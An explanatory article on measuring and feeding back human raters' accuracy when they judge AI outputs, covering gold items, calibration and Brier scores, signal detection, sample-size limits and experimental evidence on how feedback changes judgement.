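# Giving human raters feedback on their own accuracy when judging AI outputs

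## What does a rater's track record contain, and how is it measured?

A rater is a person, paid or unpaid, who judges the outputs of an AI system. Some raters compare chatbot answers, some try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and some decide which of two debating AI systems to believe. A rater's track record summarises how often their judgements were correct and, if they also state how sure they are, whether their confidence was justified. Giving raters feedback on their accuracy means showing them this record. Developers use raters' judgements to train and test models, so raters' mistakes can end up in the models, and feedback may reduce those mistakes.

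Most raters are annotators, who label or compare outputs. The journalist Joseph Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that thousands of contractors help to improve OpenAI's models. His earlier article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), describes what one group of them does. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

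*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains two standard ways developers use such ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimisation, the developer skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers that people compared. Both methods usually treat the human label as correct, although the paper cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

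Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find and fix its faults. They act as raters when they decide whether an attack has worked. Debate judges mostly take part in research experiments, where two experts (often AI systems) argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one or gives each a probability. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. They hope both methods will let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

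Few raters seem to find out whether they were right. Telling them requires a known correct answer, and *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) lists the usual obstacles to getting one: labels are expensive to gather, experts are hard to recruit in large numbers, privacy rules restrict access to the data, and sometimes no agreed standard exists. Preference judgements have a deeper problem, because two careful people may prefer different answers. In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, if 60% of careful readers would choose answer A over answer B, a fully attentive annotator and an equally attentive expert will agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A company also can't work out an annotator's accuracy from the finished model, because training mixes that annotator's labels with everybody else's and often with labels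 from AI systems.

Employers make matters worse when they don't explain clearly how they judge raters. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Only 14% said the metrics for remaining in good standing were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. Some never heard why a task had failed review, and one asked, "How can you improve if you don't know that?" The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be over-represented, but the survey is one of the few direct studies of professional raters.

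Red-teamers get a little more feedback, since they can see whether the model produces the kind of answer they are trying to elicit. A former worker for the vendor Outlier described two-hour slots of this work that were unpaid if it didn't. But eliciting an answer does not settle whether it was actually harmful, and red-teamers may get no feedback on that judgement.

### Kinds of feedback

Suppose a rater calls an answer sound, with 90% confidence, but the answer contains an invented citation. An employer giving outcome feedback, which covers one judgement at a time, would tell the rater that this one was wrong. A running accuracy score adds up the outcomes ("13 right out of 20") and need not show which judgements were wrong. Calibration feedback compares stated confidence with results, for instance by showing the rater that their 90% judgements turn out right 70% of the time. An explanation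 of the error would identify the invented citation and show how to check it. Pay tied to accuracy gives the rater a reason to try harder, but it may carry no information.

Researchers often combine several kinds of feedback, which makes it impossible to tell which kind caused an effect. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) did this in an experiment on a task related to judging AI outputs, in which 241 participants predicted people's incomes from personal profiles. One group made 20 predictions in a feedback session. After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer and whether their confidence had matched the result. At the end of the session, they saw their accuracy, their average confidence, a plain verdict such as a tendency to be over-confident, and a chart of confidence against accuracy in five bands. The group therefore received outcome feedback, an accuracy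 score and calibration feedback together, and also made 20 more practice predictions than the others.

The same experiment separated pay from information fairly well. A different group could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction and later convert the coins into money. The researchers hid the running balance so that nobody could work out the right answers from it. The separation was incomplete because participants could also earn a $1 bonus for accuracy above 90%.

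### Gold items

Scoring a rater requires some items whose answers are already known. These are called gold items, and they are mixed into the ordinary work to test or teach raters. The practice is older than chatbots. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, gives the example of reCAPTCHA, the website test that gave each visitor one item with a known answer and one without, and used the visitor's answer to the first to decide how far to trust their answer to the second. CrowdFlower, an early crowdsourcing company, gave its customers tools for adding "gold data" to their tasks.

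Employers can use the same gold items to police workers or to train them. He and colleagues mention spotting inattentive workers, removing weak ones and weighting some people's labels more than others', but also training workers and correcting their understanding of a task as they go. Much of the literature is about policing. For example, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that pays annotators a bonus if their answers to gold items pass a statistical test. It derives two requirements for a good gold item in preference data: its answer should be highly certain, and it should look like the rest of the work. Keeping the items hidden takes effort. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that a small pool leads to repeats, which workers notice and flag.

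Gold items must have indisputable answers, so they are probably easier than the work as a whole, and a score on them may overstate the rater's accuracy. A rater who gets 90% of the clear cases right could be doing much worse on the ambiguous ones, where good judgement matters more and there is no answer key.

### One rater, twenty judgements

For example, a rater judges 20 gold items, saying whether each output is sound or faulty and how likely that verdict is to be right. The rater is 90% confident in 10 of the judgements, of which 7 are correct, and 60% confident in the other 10, of which 6 are correct.

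| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Share right | Gap from confidence | Total squared error | Total log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 2.50 | 7.65 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.00 | 2.40 | 6.73 |
| Both | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.10 (weighted) | 4.90 | 14.38 |

Accuracy is the share of judgements that were right, which for this rater was 13 out of 20, or 65%. It does not include confidence. The rater's mean confidence was 75%, so they were over-confident by 10 points overall.

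Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of correct judgements at that confidence. A well-calibrated rater is right nine times in ten when claiming 90%. The usual summary, and the one Ma and colleagues use, is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the judgements into bands by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of judgements:

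ECE = (10/20) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (10/20) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The ECE equals the overall 10-point gap here because the rater isn't under-confident in either band. If the rater had been over-confident in one band and under-confident in the other, the two errors would have partly cancelled in the overall gap but not in the ECE. However, a rater who gave the same verdicts but wrote "65%" beside each one would get the best possible ECE, zero, without giving any indication of which judgements to trust.

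The Brier score is harder to satisfy this way. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct verdict as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better. A correct judgement at 90% adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.81. Over all 20 judgements the total is 4.90 and the average is 0.245. Writing "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the rater's stated confidence is almost useless as it stands. Three mistakes made at 90% confidence account for almost half of the total.

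The Brier score can be split into parts, one of which calibration feedback could reduce. Statisticians call this part reliability, a confusing name because zero is ideal. It is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which for this rater is half of 0.20², or 0.02. If the rater had said 70% instead of 90% on the first ten items, with the same verdicts, the Brier score would have fallen by 0.02, to 0.225. The rest of the score depends on how hard the items were for this rater and on how well the rater's stated confidence separated good judgements from bad ones.

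Calibration can therefore improve while the judgements themselves get no better, so a study that reports only calibration can suggest a gain in skill that did not occur. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants learned to recognise blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell, in medical images. They first practised with the correct answer after every trial, then with an AI system's predictions, and finally took a test without either. Only the group that had seen the worse-calibrated version of the AI's probabilities became better calibrated, and it gained little or nothing over the others in telling the cells apart.

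The logarithmic score also uses the stated probability, but penalises confident errors more heavily. The penalty for each judgement is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the rater gave to the verdict that turned out to be correct. A verdict given at 90% has a penalty of 0.11 if it is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong verdict at 100% is infinite, so people who use the score often cap the allowed probabilities. The rater in the example has an average penalty of 0.719, slightly worse than the 0.693 they would get by writing "50%" throughout. The Brier score rates the same confidence statements as very slightly better than writing "50%" throughout.

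With both scores, a rater gets the best expected result by stating what they honestly believe, which matters if money depends on the score, as it can for debate judges. Suppose a rater thinks a verdict has a 70% chance of being right. Saying "70%" gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and exaggerating to "90%" worsens it to 0.25. ECE lacks this property, as the example of the rater with the uniform "65%" shows.

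### What kind of mistakes?

The measures described so far don't distinguish between two kinds of error. A miss is a faulty output that the rater passed as sound, and a false alarm is a sound output that the rater called faulty. Suppose that 10 of the 20 outputs were faulty. Our rater caught 5 of them and passed 8 of the 10 sound ones, making 5 misses and 2 false alarms, for an accuracy of 65%. A colleague who judged the same items was also 65% accurate, but caught 8 of the faulty outputs and passed only 5 of the sound ones, making 2 misses and 5 false alarms.

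Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish such cases. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct outputs from faulty ones, regardless of any leaning towards one answer. A common measure of it, d′, converts the share of faulty outputs caught and the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged into positions on a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Those shares are 50% and 20% for our rater, and 80% and 50% for the colleague. Both have a d′ of 0.84, so they are equally good at seeing faults. But our rater has a higher decision threshold, which means needing more evidence before calling an output faulty. If they were shown only their accuracy scores, both would get the same feedback, although one may need to flag more outputs and the other fewer.

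Their scores also depend on prevalence, the share of outputs that are faulty. If only 1 output in 10 were faulty and both raters kept the same rates of misses and false alarms, our rater's accuracy would rise to 77% and the colleague's would fall to 53%. A person who passed everything without reading it would reach 90%. An employer may well include a much higher share of faulty outputs in the gold set than raters see in real work, and a rater's accuracy on gold items is then a poor guide to their accuracy on real ones. Reporting misses and false alarms separately avoids most of this problem.

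### How far to trust a short record

Twenty judgements are too few to measure a rater's accuracy precisely. If the items are a random sample of the work and the judgements are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p on n items is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.65 and n = 20, the margin is 0.21, so the rater's long-run accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 44% and 86%. That range includes the 50% expected from coin-flipping, and someone who guessed every time would get 13 or more right on about 13% of such tests.

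The margin of error shrinks slowly as a rater judges more items. A margin of 10 points takes about 88 items, and a margin of 5 points takes about 350. Measuring a change in one rater's accuracy to within 5 points would take even more, roughly 700 items before the feedback and 700 after it. Experiments avoid this problem by averaging over people. In the feedback group of Ma and colleagues, 55 people each made 20 predictions in the main task, and the combined 1,100 predictions can show an average effect that one person's 20 could not.

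The calibration figures are less reliable than the accuracy figure, because they divide the same few judgements into bands. Our rater got 7 out of 10 right at 90% confidence, which could be over-confidence or chance. A rater who really was right 90% of the time would do that badly, or worse, in about 7% of sets of ten. Chance also pushes ECE up in small samples, because ECE cannot go below zero. A perfectly calibrated person who made ten judgements at 90% and ten at 60% would have an average ECE of about 0.095, almost the same as the 0.10 in the example. The income experiment divided 20 predictions into five bands, an average of four per band.

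The same arithmetic applies to employers' accuracy targets. One worker quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had to reach 97% accuracy. On a check of 20 items, a single error lowers the score to 95%, so a rater whose true accuracy is exactly 97% would miss the target 46% of the time. For preference data, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many of an annotator's labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a diligent annotator from a careless one. The number was between 100 and 500 on three of the four datasets they examined, even under generous assumptions. They remark that a company able to afford that much expert time could hire the experts to do the annotation instead.

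The standard recommendations on gold items don't solve the problem either, because they serve another purpose. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler asked how many questions with known answers to include when correcting each worker's bias before averaging everyone's estimates of a number, such as a price. Too few gold items leave the bias uncorrected, and too many take effort away from the real questions. When the gold items alone determine the correction, the best number is roughly the square root of each worker's total number of questions, or about 10 in 100. That may work well for the pooled estimate, but one rater's accuracy measured on 10 items has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way.

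So 20 items are too few to tell a rater "you are 65% accurate." An employer could accurately say "you got 13 of these 20 right" and add the range from 44% to 86%, but that would do little to help the rater decide whether to change anything. Outcome feedback is less affected by a short record, because the rater can still look at what went wrong on a particular gold item. A more precise score requires waiting for more gold items. An annotator who labels 1,000 items a week, with one gold item in every 20, would have the necessary 350 after seven weeks if the work stayed the same for that long, but one worker interviewed for the union's report said that her tasks now change every day.

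## How can seeing a track record change someone's judgement?

The rater in the earlier example got 13 of 20 judgements right, with an average confidence of 75%. Someone who sees a record like that can respond in three ways. They can learn better checks, such as looking up a citation even when it seems plausible, and get better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. They can lower their decision threshold and flag outputs on weaker evidence, without noticing any more in each output than before. Or they can keep the same verdicts but report lower confidence, writing 70% where they used to write 90%.

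The table shows how each response would look if the rater then judged 100 faulty outputs and 100 sound ones. The numbers are illustrative, and a real rater could change in several ways at once.

| | Misses (of 100 faulty) | False alarms (of 100 sound) | Accuracy | d′ | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 50 | 20 | 65% | 0.84 | 75% |
| Better cues | 37 | 12 | 75.5% | 1.51 | 75% |
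| Lower threshold | 20 | 50 | 65% | 0.84 | 75% |
| Restated confidence | 50 | 20 | 65% | 0.84 | 65% |

Only the rater with better cues makes fewer errors of both kinds. Lowering the threshold removes 30 misses but adds 30 false alarms, so accuracy stays the same. This may still be worthwhile if a missed fault is worse for the developer than an unnecessary second check. Restating confidence doesn't change the labels, but it stops the rater from overstating how reliable those labels are. The rater with better cues is now well calibrated on average too, because their accuracy has risen to match their confidence.

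### Mistaking a threshold shift for skill

Accuracy depends on the share of outputs that are faulty, so when most of the test items are faulty, lowering the threshold for calling an output faulty looks like an improvement in skill. The threshold shift in the table would raise the rater's accuracy from 56% to 74% if 80% of the test items were faulty, and from 50% to 80% if all of them were.

This has happened in research on misinformation. Bad News is an online game in which players practise the tricks of people who spread fake news, and researchers had published several data sets as evidence that such games protect people against misinformation. In one of these studies, by Basol and colleagues, participants also rated three true tweets, but the published report left those ratings out. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham restored them and re-analysed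 the study alongside four other data sets, using signal detection measures. They found that the training had changed how readily people called tweets false in general, but not their ability to tell true from false. *Mixed News* also reports new data with much the same pattern, but leaves open whether players really found the tweets less believable or just used the rating scale differently.

Adding feedback to the game does not seem to help much. Leder and colleagues reported an improvement in discrimination after adding feedback exercises, but the effect was negligible. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025), which used Indian news headlines, found no improvement.

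Feedback after every judgement can also move a person's threshold without adding skill. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022), 518 adults did a visual task across two experiments, and about half were told after each trial whether they were right. Feedback reduced their bias towards one answer, but it did not improve their ability to see the difference or make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This suggests that people used the feedback to change their strategy. It is weaker evidence about raters of AI outputs, because they can learn where to look and what to check, while people trying to see a faint difference may have nothing comparable to learn.

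The form of the feedback may also matter. *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently* reports the reverse pattern in another visual task, where participants judged a tiny offset between two lines. Feedback after a whole block of trials improved their discrimination but didn't change their threshold, possibly because a score for a whole block doesn't tell people which of the two answers they overuse, so they don't know which way to move the threshold. If so, that is another reason to report misses and false alarms separately. Employers also need to watch the mix of gold items, since a stream of mostly faulty or mostly sound items can itself shift a rater's threshold.

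Confidence can change without feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), an experiment on people's use of outside aids instead of their own memory, participants underestimated themselves by an average of 14.5 points at the start and 6.3 at the end. The change was significant in both the group that received feedback and the group that didn't. Researchers who measured only one group, before and after feedback, would wrongly credit all of that improvement to the feedback.

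### Learning when to believe an AI system

Outcome feedback improves people's ability to tell correct AI answers from wrong ones when they have a useful cue to learn. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust*, using an AI system's stated confidence as the cue. They recruited 200 people online, and each completed 50 trials. In each trial, the participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident the AI was, and said whether the AI was correct or wrong. The participant immediately found out whether that judgement was right, and earned one cent if it was.

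There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so looking at them harder couldn't help. The AI was "correct" half the time, and the researchers generated its confidence scores so that an ideal observer could use them to tell correct answers from wrong ones 97% of the time.

Li and Steyvers also built a model of how participants learned. It assumes that a participant converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into a perceived accuracy, v, which is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right. The conversion is a straight line in log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has log-odds of 2.20, and 10% has log-odds of −2.20. The equation is:

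log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The intercept, b, is the participant's baseline trust in the AI. The slope, w, is how strongly the participant responds to differences in the AI's confidence. Someone who took the AI's confidence at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. Someone with a negative slope would trust the AI less when it was more confident.

After each trial, the participant learns whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0). The prediction error, δ, is the difference between that result and what the participant expected, and it changes both the intercept and the slope:

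δ = g − v

new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to explain conditioning. The learning rates, α_b and α_w, set the size of each adjustment. Each rate has one value when the AI was right and another when it was wrong, because people may learn more from one result than the other.

For example, consider a participant with the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, who is dealing with an overconfident AI. The AI reports 90% confidence. The participant's log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a perceived accuracy of 89%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. Li and Steyvers estimated learning rates of 0.46 for the intercept and 0.05 for the slope after an overconfident AI's errors, which gives:

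new b = 0.60 + 0.46 × (−0.89) = 0.19

new w = 0.69 + 0.05 × (−0.89) × 2.20 = 0.59

The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the participant will think it has an 82% chance of being right. Most of the change is in baseline trust, so the participant also becomes warier of the AI's other answers. When it reports 50%, perceived accuracy falls from 65% to 55%. If the AI had been right, perceived accuracy at 90% would have risen only to about 92%, because the participant already expected a correct answer.

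An error at low confidence raises the slope w instead of lowering it, because the log-odds of the AI's confidence are negative and multiplying them by a negative prediction error gives a positive number. The AI was unsure when it was wrong, which is a reason to take its confidence more seriously.

Participants learned quickly. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with a standard AI, from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. In a fourth group, where high confidence from the AI signalled an error, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, although many participants never learned the reversal.

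Participants got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and didn't just change how readily they accepted answers. With the standard AI, they at first accepted 48% of its wrong answers (misses) and rejected 28% of its correct ones (false alarms). By the end they accepted 18% of the wrong answers and rejected 10% of the correct ones. Those group averages correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.6 to 2.2.

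Participants also moved their thresholds when the AI's bias required it. With the overconfident AI, the best policy was to believe an answer only if the AI reported more than about 75% confidence. Based on the model's average estimates, participants at first tended to believe anything above roughly 25%, but by the last trial this cut-off had risen to about 66%. The model is a simplification, but it matched 75% of participants' individual decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

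Participants learned how reliable the AI was, but they did not get better at checking its answers, because the answers contained nothing to check. A rater who learned in this way would know when to distrust a particular model but would be no better at spotting an invented citation, and the lesson could become useless if the developer replaced the model. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the cue was a single number that the researchers had made highly informative, and feedback was immediate and always accurate. Participants never stated their confidence in their own judgements, so the experiment can't show whether feedback would have made that confidence more accurate.

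### Why feedback can make people worse

Feedback has a less reliable record outside laboratory tasks like this one. The best-known evidence is *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis by the management researchers Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi that covers 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but performance got worse in more than a third of the comparisons.

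Some of those negative results must be due to chance. Even if feedback improved performance by 0.4 standard deviations in every setting, about one in ten comparisons between two groups of 20 people would come out negative. That is well below the third that did, so feedback probably did harm in some settings. None of the comparisons involved people judging modern AI systems.

Kluger and DeNisi proposed that people compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close the gap. People can attend to only a few gaps at once, and feedback changes which ones they attend to. It may direct their attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves. In their meta-analysis, feedback became less effective as attention moved away from the task and towards the self. A message such as "you missed three invented citations, so open every link" keeps a rater's attention on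 the task, whereas "you are in the bottom fifth of annotators" may make the rater worry about their standing or their job.

Kluger and DeNisi's shorter account, *Feedback Interventions* (1998), gives two reasons why attention to the self harms performance. It uses up mental resources that the task needs, and it provokes emotions that interfere with the work. Feedback containing praise or destructive criticism was associated with smaller gains than feedback containing neither. The theory also predicts more harm on complex tasks, which leave less mental capacity to spare. Consistent with this, feedback worked better on simple or familiar tasks than on difficult ones. Evaluating a long AI answer is often difficult, so raters may be particularly at risk of this harm.

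The explanation is less secure than the finding that effects vary, because it rests on comparisons between studies, and those that used praise may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also deals mainly with motivation. Kluger and DeNisi set aside the effects of feedback on learning, although they mention one old and suggestive example. Sidney Pressey's self-scoring device showed students whether each of their multiple-choice answers was correct. It improved learning in most cases but reduced it in some, including for Russian vocabulary. So right-or-wrong feedback can reduce learning even when it contains no praise or criticism.

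*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), a later meta-analysis, found more encouraging results. It combined 994 effects from 435 studies in education, including the educational part of Kluger and DeNisi's data. The average effect, excluding extreme values, was 0.48 standard deviations, and only 17% of the effects were negative. The average varied widely with the content of the feedback. It was 0.24 for rewards and punishments, and 0.46 for corrective feedback, which typically tells students whether they were right and gives the correct answer. Feedback that also helped students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation had an average effect of 0.99, though that figure comes from only 42 effects.

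These averages are probably somewhat too high. The effect was 0.42 in studies with a control group and 0.63 in studies that only compared people before and after. It was also larger in journal articles than in dissertations, which suggests that disappointing results often went unpublished. Still, the least informative feedback helped least, which supports part of Kluger and DeNisi's argument. Of the interventions that lowered students' motivation, 86% were uninformative rewards or punishments.

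Researchers disagree about whether negative feedback is worse for people's performance than positive feedback. Kluger and DeNisi found no difference on average between telling people about their successes and about their failures. Macquarie University's *Your annual review isn’t helping* (2026) describes a newer review of 173 studies, led by Emma Heine, which concluded that positive feedback reliably improves performance and that negative feedback works only when the giver and recipient trust each other. A rater who knows a reviewer only through comments on a web page has no such relationship. But more than half of the studies in this field don't specify whether the feedback was positive or negative, so the newer conclusion rests on less evidence than the total of 173 suggests.

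Incorrect feedback can also do harm. In *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* (2023), biased feedback worsened participants' judgements of small visual offsets, whether it came after each trial or after a block of trials. Performance rebounded once the biased feedback stopped. A gold item whose answer key is wrong could mislead raters in a similar way, and conscientious raters might be the most likely to adopt the error.

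Kluger and DeNisi advised combining feedback with clear goals, which tend to keep attention on the task, and testing whether the feedback works before relying on it. For raters, a goal could be to check every citation before giving a verdict. A target such as 97% accuracy is also a goal, but raters can't tell from it what to do differently.

### Vague praise and criticism

A reviewer on an annotation project may send a rater written comments instead of a score. Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026), in *Performance-Feedback*, studied such comments in a related setting. 847 people wrote short essays about a picture, and ten evaluators graded each essay from 1 to 5. Most writers then received comments from one evaluator, who was not allowed to mention the grade. The writers estimated their average grade before and after reading the comments, so the researchers could check whether a writer had understood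 what the evaluator thought of the essay.

On average, the writers moved their estimates by about 0.45 points for each point of difference between the evaluator's hidden grade and their own earlier estimate. A writer who expected a 3 and got comments from someone who had given a 2 would typically lower the estimate to about 2.55. The writers did not react significantly more to good news than to bad, although the evaluators were strangers. Their revisions were in the right direction but too small to bring their estimates into line with their actual average grades.

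The writers managed this even though the evaluators softened their comments. A separate group of evaluators, who knew the writers would never see their comments, were 0.36 standard deviations less positive about essays with the same grade. The softening was greatest for weak essays and absent for the best ones. Comments sent to the writer of an essay graded 1 or 2 were about as positive as private comments on an essay graded 3. The writers seem to have allowed for this politeness, but it makes vague comments harder to interpret, and a rater who is new to a project may not know how much to discount them.

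Tone was also linked to what people did. Some writers could choose between a bonus that depended on their essay's rank and a lottery with fixed odds. Those with more positive comments were more likely to choose the bonus, even among writers with similar expectations and final grades. A one standard deviation difference in tone went with a difference of about 10 percentage points in the likelihood of choosing it. The researchers did not assign tone at random, so it may reflect something else about the comments, but encouragement could plausibly make people act more boldly without changing their estimate of how well they did. A rater might then give firmer verdicts without better grounds for them.

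Improving the work itself seemed to require concrete comments. Another 188 writers could revise their essays after reading their comments, and 37% did. New evaluators gave the revised essays an average of 3.27, up from 3.09. Among the writers who revised, comments that were one standard deviation more concrete went with an extra gain of 0.11 points, while revisions that followed the vaguest comments brought no clear improvement. All of these writers had received comments, so some of the overall gain may come from having five more minutes to work on the essay. The experiment also measured one revision of the same essay, whereas a rater has to apply a reviewer's comments to outputs that neither of them has seen.

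## Do people judge AI outputs better after feedback?

In the experiments closest to a rater's job, people try to tell AI-made text, pictures or voices from human-made ones. This task is narrower than judging the quality of an answer, and most of the participants were volunteers or online workers, not professional raters. But every item has a known right answer, so researchers can tell participants immediately whether they were right. The results conflict. Feedback helped people recognise AI-written Czech but made no measurable difference when people tried to spot AI-generated pictures.

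### AI-written text

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of short texts. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the first 500 words of texts from a varied Czech collection and asked it to continue each one in the same style. Each pair had about 100 words of the model's continuation and about 100 words by the original author. Participants said which text was easier to read and which one a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

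Each participant saw 20 pairs: 17 that counted towards the results and 3 that were attention checks. The researchers assigned people at random to two groups. One group found out after every pair whether they were right and which text was which. The other saw only a summary of their results at the end.

The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time (95% interval 62.4% to 67.8%), and the group without feedback was right 55.4% of the time (52.0% to 58.7%). A shift in threshold can't explain this difference, because every pair contained exactly one AI text, and a participant who had become more suspicious of everything would still have had to choose between the two. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without.

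The advantage built up during the session. In the researchers' statistical model, each further trial added 0.053 to the log-odds of a correct answer in the feedback group (95% interval 0.027 to 0.079), while the other group showed no significant trend. There are 19 steps from the first of 20 trials to the last, so the total gain is 19 × 0.053, or about 1.01. To turn that into probabilities, suppose that the group's average accuracy of 65.1%, which is a log-odds of 0.62, falls halfway through:

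first trial: 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12, or about 53%

last trial: 0.62 + 0.50 = 1.12, or about 75%

At the lower end of the interval, accuracy would rise from 59% to 71%, and at the upper end, from 47% to 80%. These figures are only illustrative because they assume a steady rise, whereas the group's actual accuracy went up and down from trial to trial. The researchers warn that an apparent jump after the first trial may be noise. The feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half.

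Participants seem to have learned, in large part, that their assumptions were wrong. They found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the participant found the human text more readable, compared with 3.4 times as high with feedback. The group without feedback also seems to have expected AI text to be static and formal, and did worse when it wasn't.

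Several people in that group were wrong far more often than if they had guessed. Someone who is right only a quarter of the time can tell the texts apart quite well but has the labels reversed, and a few corrections could fix that. No one in the feedback group showed this pattern. Raters may have similar false beliefs, such as that a fluent answer is probably correct, and feedback could plausibly correct those quickly too.

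Average confidence on a 1-to-7 scale was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. Without feedback, people became less accurate as they became more confident, and their most confident answers were right less than half the time. With feedback, the most confident answers were much more accurate, but the rise in accuracy with confidence within that group was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Feedback clearly removed a misleading link between confidence and accuracy, but there is weaker evidence that it made confidence a good guide to accuracy. Because the ratings aren't probabilities, they can't be used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE).

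Feedback continued until the last trial, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done after it stopped. Most participants came from a university's pool of volunteers and students, and their average age was 24. They read short passages by a single model, GPT-4o, and text from newer models may contain different clues. Participants also didn't have to check facts, and GPT-4o's prompt stated that its text did not need to be factually correct.

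### Confidence and the use of AI advice

Ma and colleagues did test people after the feedback had stopped. Their income-prediction experiments, published in 2024, are older and less like a rater's work, but they also show what happens when people with better-calibrated confidence get AI advice.

The 241-person experiment compared the feedback session, the betting condition and a third method called "think the opposite". Before stating their confidence, participants using the third method had to name features of the profile that pointed to the other answer and the most likely reason they might be wrong. A control group received none of these. The four groups, of 55 to 67 people each, did not differ significantly in accuracy or ECE on ten warm-up predictions.

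On the 20 main predictions, all three methods produced significantly higher accuracy than the control condition. Feedback and thinking the opposite also significantly lowered ECE, but betting did not. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in charts, so they are hard to compare with other results.

The betting and think-the-opposite groups never learned any correct answers in the main task, so they can't have become more accurate by learning about their mistakes. Ma and colleagues suggest that the methods made people think more carefully. Feedback could have had the same effect, and the feedback group had also had more practice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a feedback session can improve calibration and accuracy, but weak evidence that people need to see their track record to improve.

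Participants found thinking the opposite more mentally demanding and more complicated than the alternatives. They did not rate feedback as worse than the control condition, but the feedback session doubled the number of predictions they had to make, not counting the warm-up, and required 20 more cases with known answers. Participants were also poor judges of whether they needed help. The control group was worse calibrated than the feedback group but more satisfied that its confidence was appropriate.

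A later experiment added AI advice. Of its 117 new participants, 57 first went through the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then worked through 20 cases. For each case, they made a prediction and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's prediction and confidence before giving a final answer. The AI was right in 75% of cases.

The feedback group again had a lower ECE and was more accurate, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. It averaged 78% accuracy before the advice, slightly higher than the AI. The group without feedback was not more accurate than the AI at either stage. But the feedback group's answers did not improve significantly after it saw the advice.

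Ma and colleagues measured reliance on the AI in two ways. Under-reliance is the share of the AI's correct predictions on which the participant's final answer was wrong, and it was significantly lower after feedback. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's incorrect predictions on which the participant's final answer was also wrong, and it did not change significantly. The fall in under-reliance may be largely due to better first answers, since people who start out right don't need the AI's advice. A stricter measure counts only cases where the participant initially disagreed with the AI, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. So there is little evidence that feedback made people better at deciding when to change their minds.

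Feedback made participants more likely to go with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, when the two disagreed. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right, as it was in 7 out of 20 cases in the mix the researchers chose. Similarly, better calibration might make a rater who checks answers with an AI assistant more likely to defer to the assistant when it is confidently wrong.

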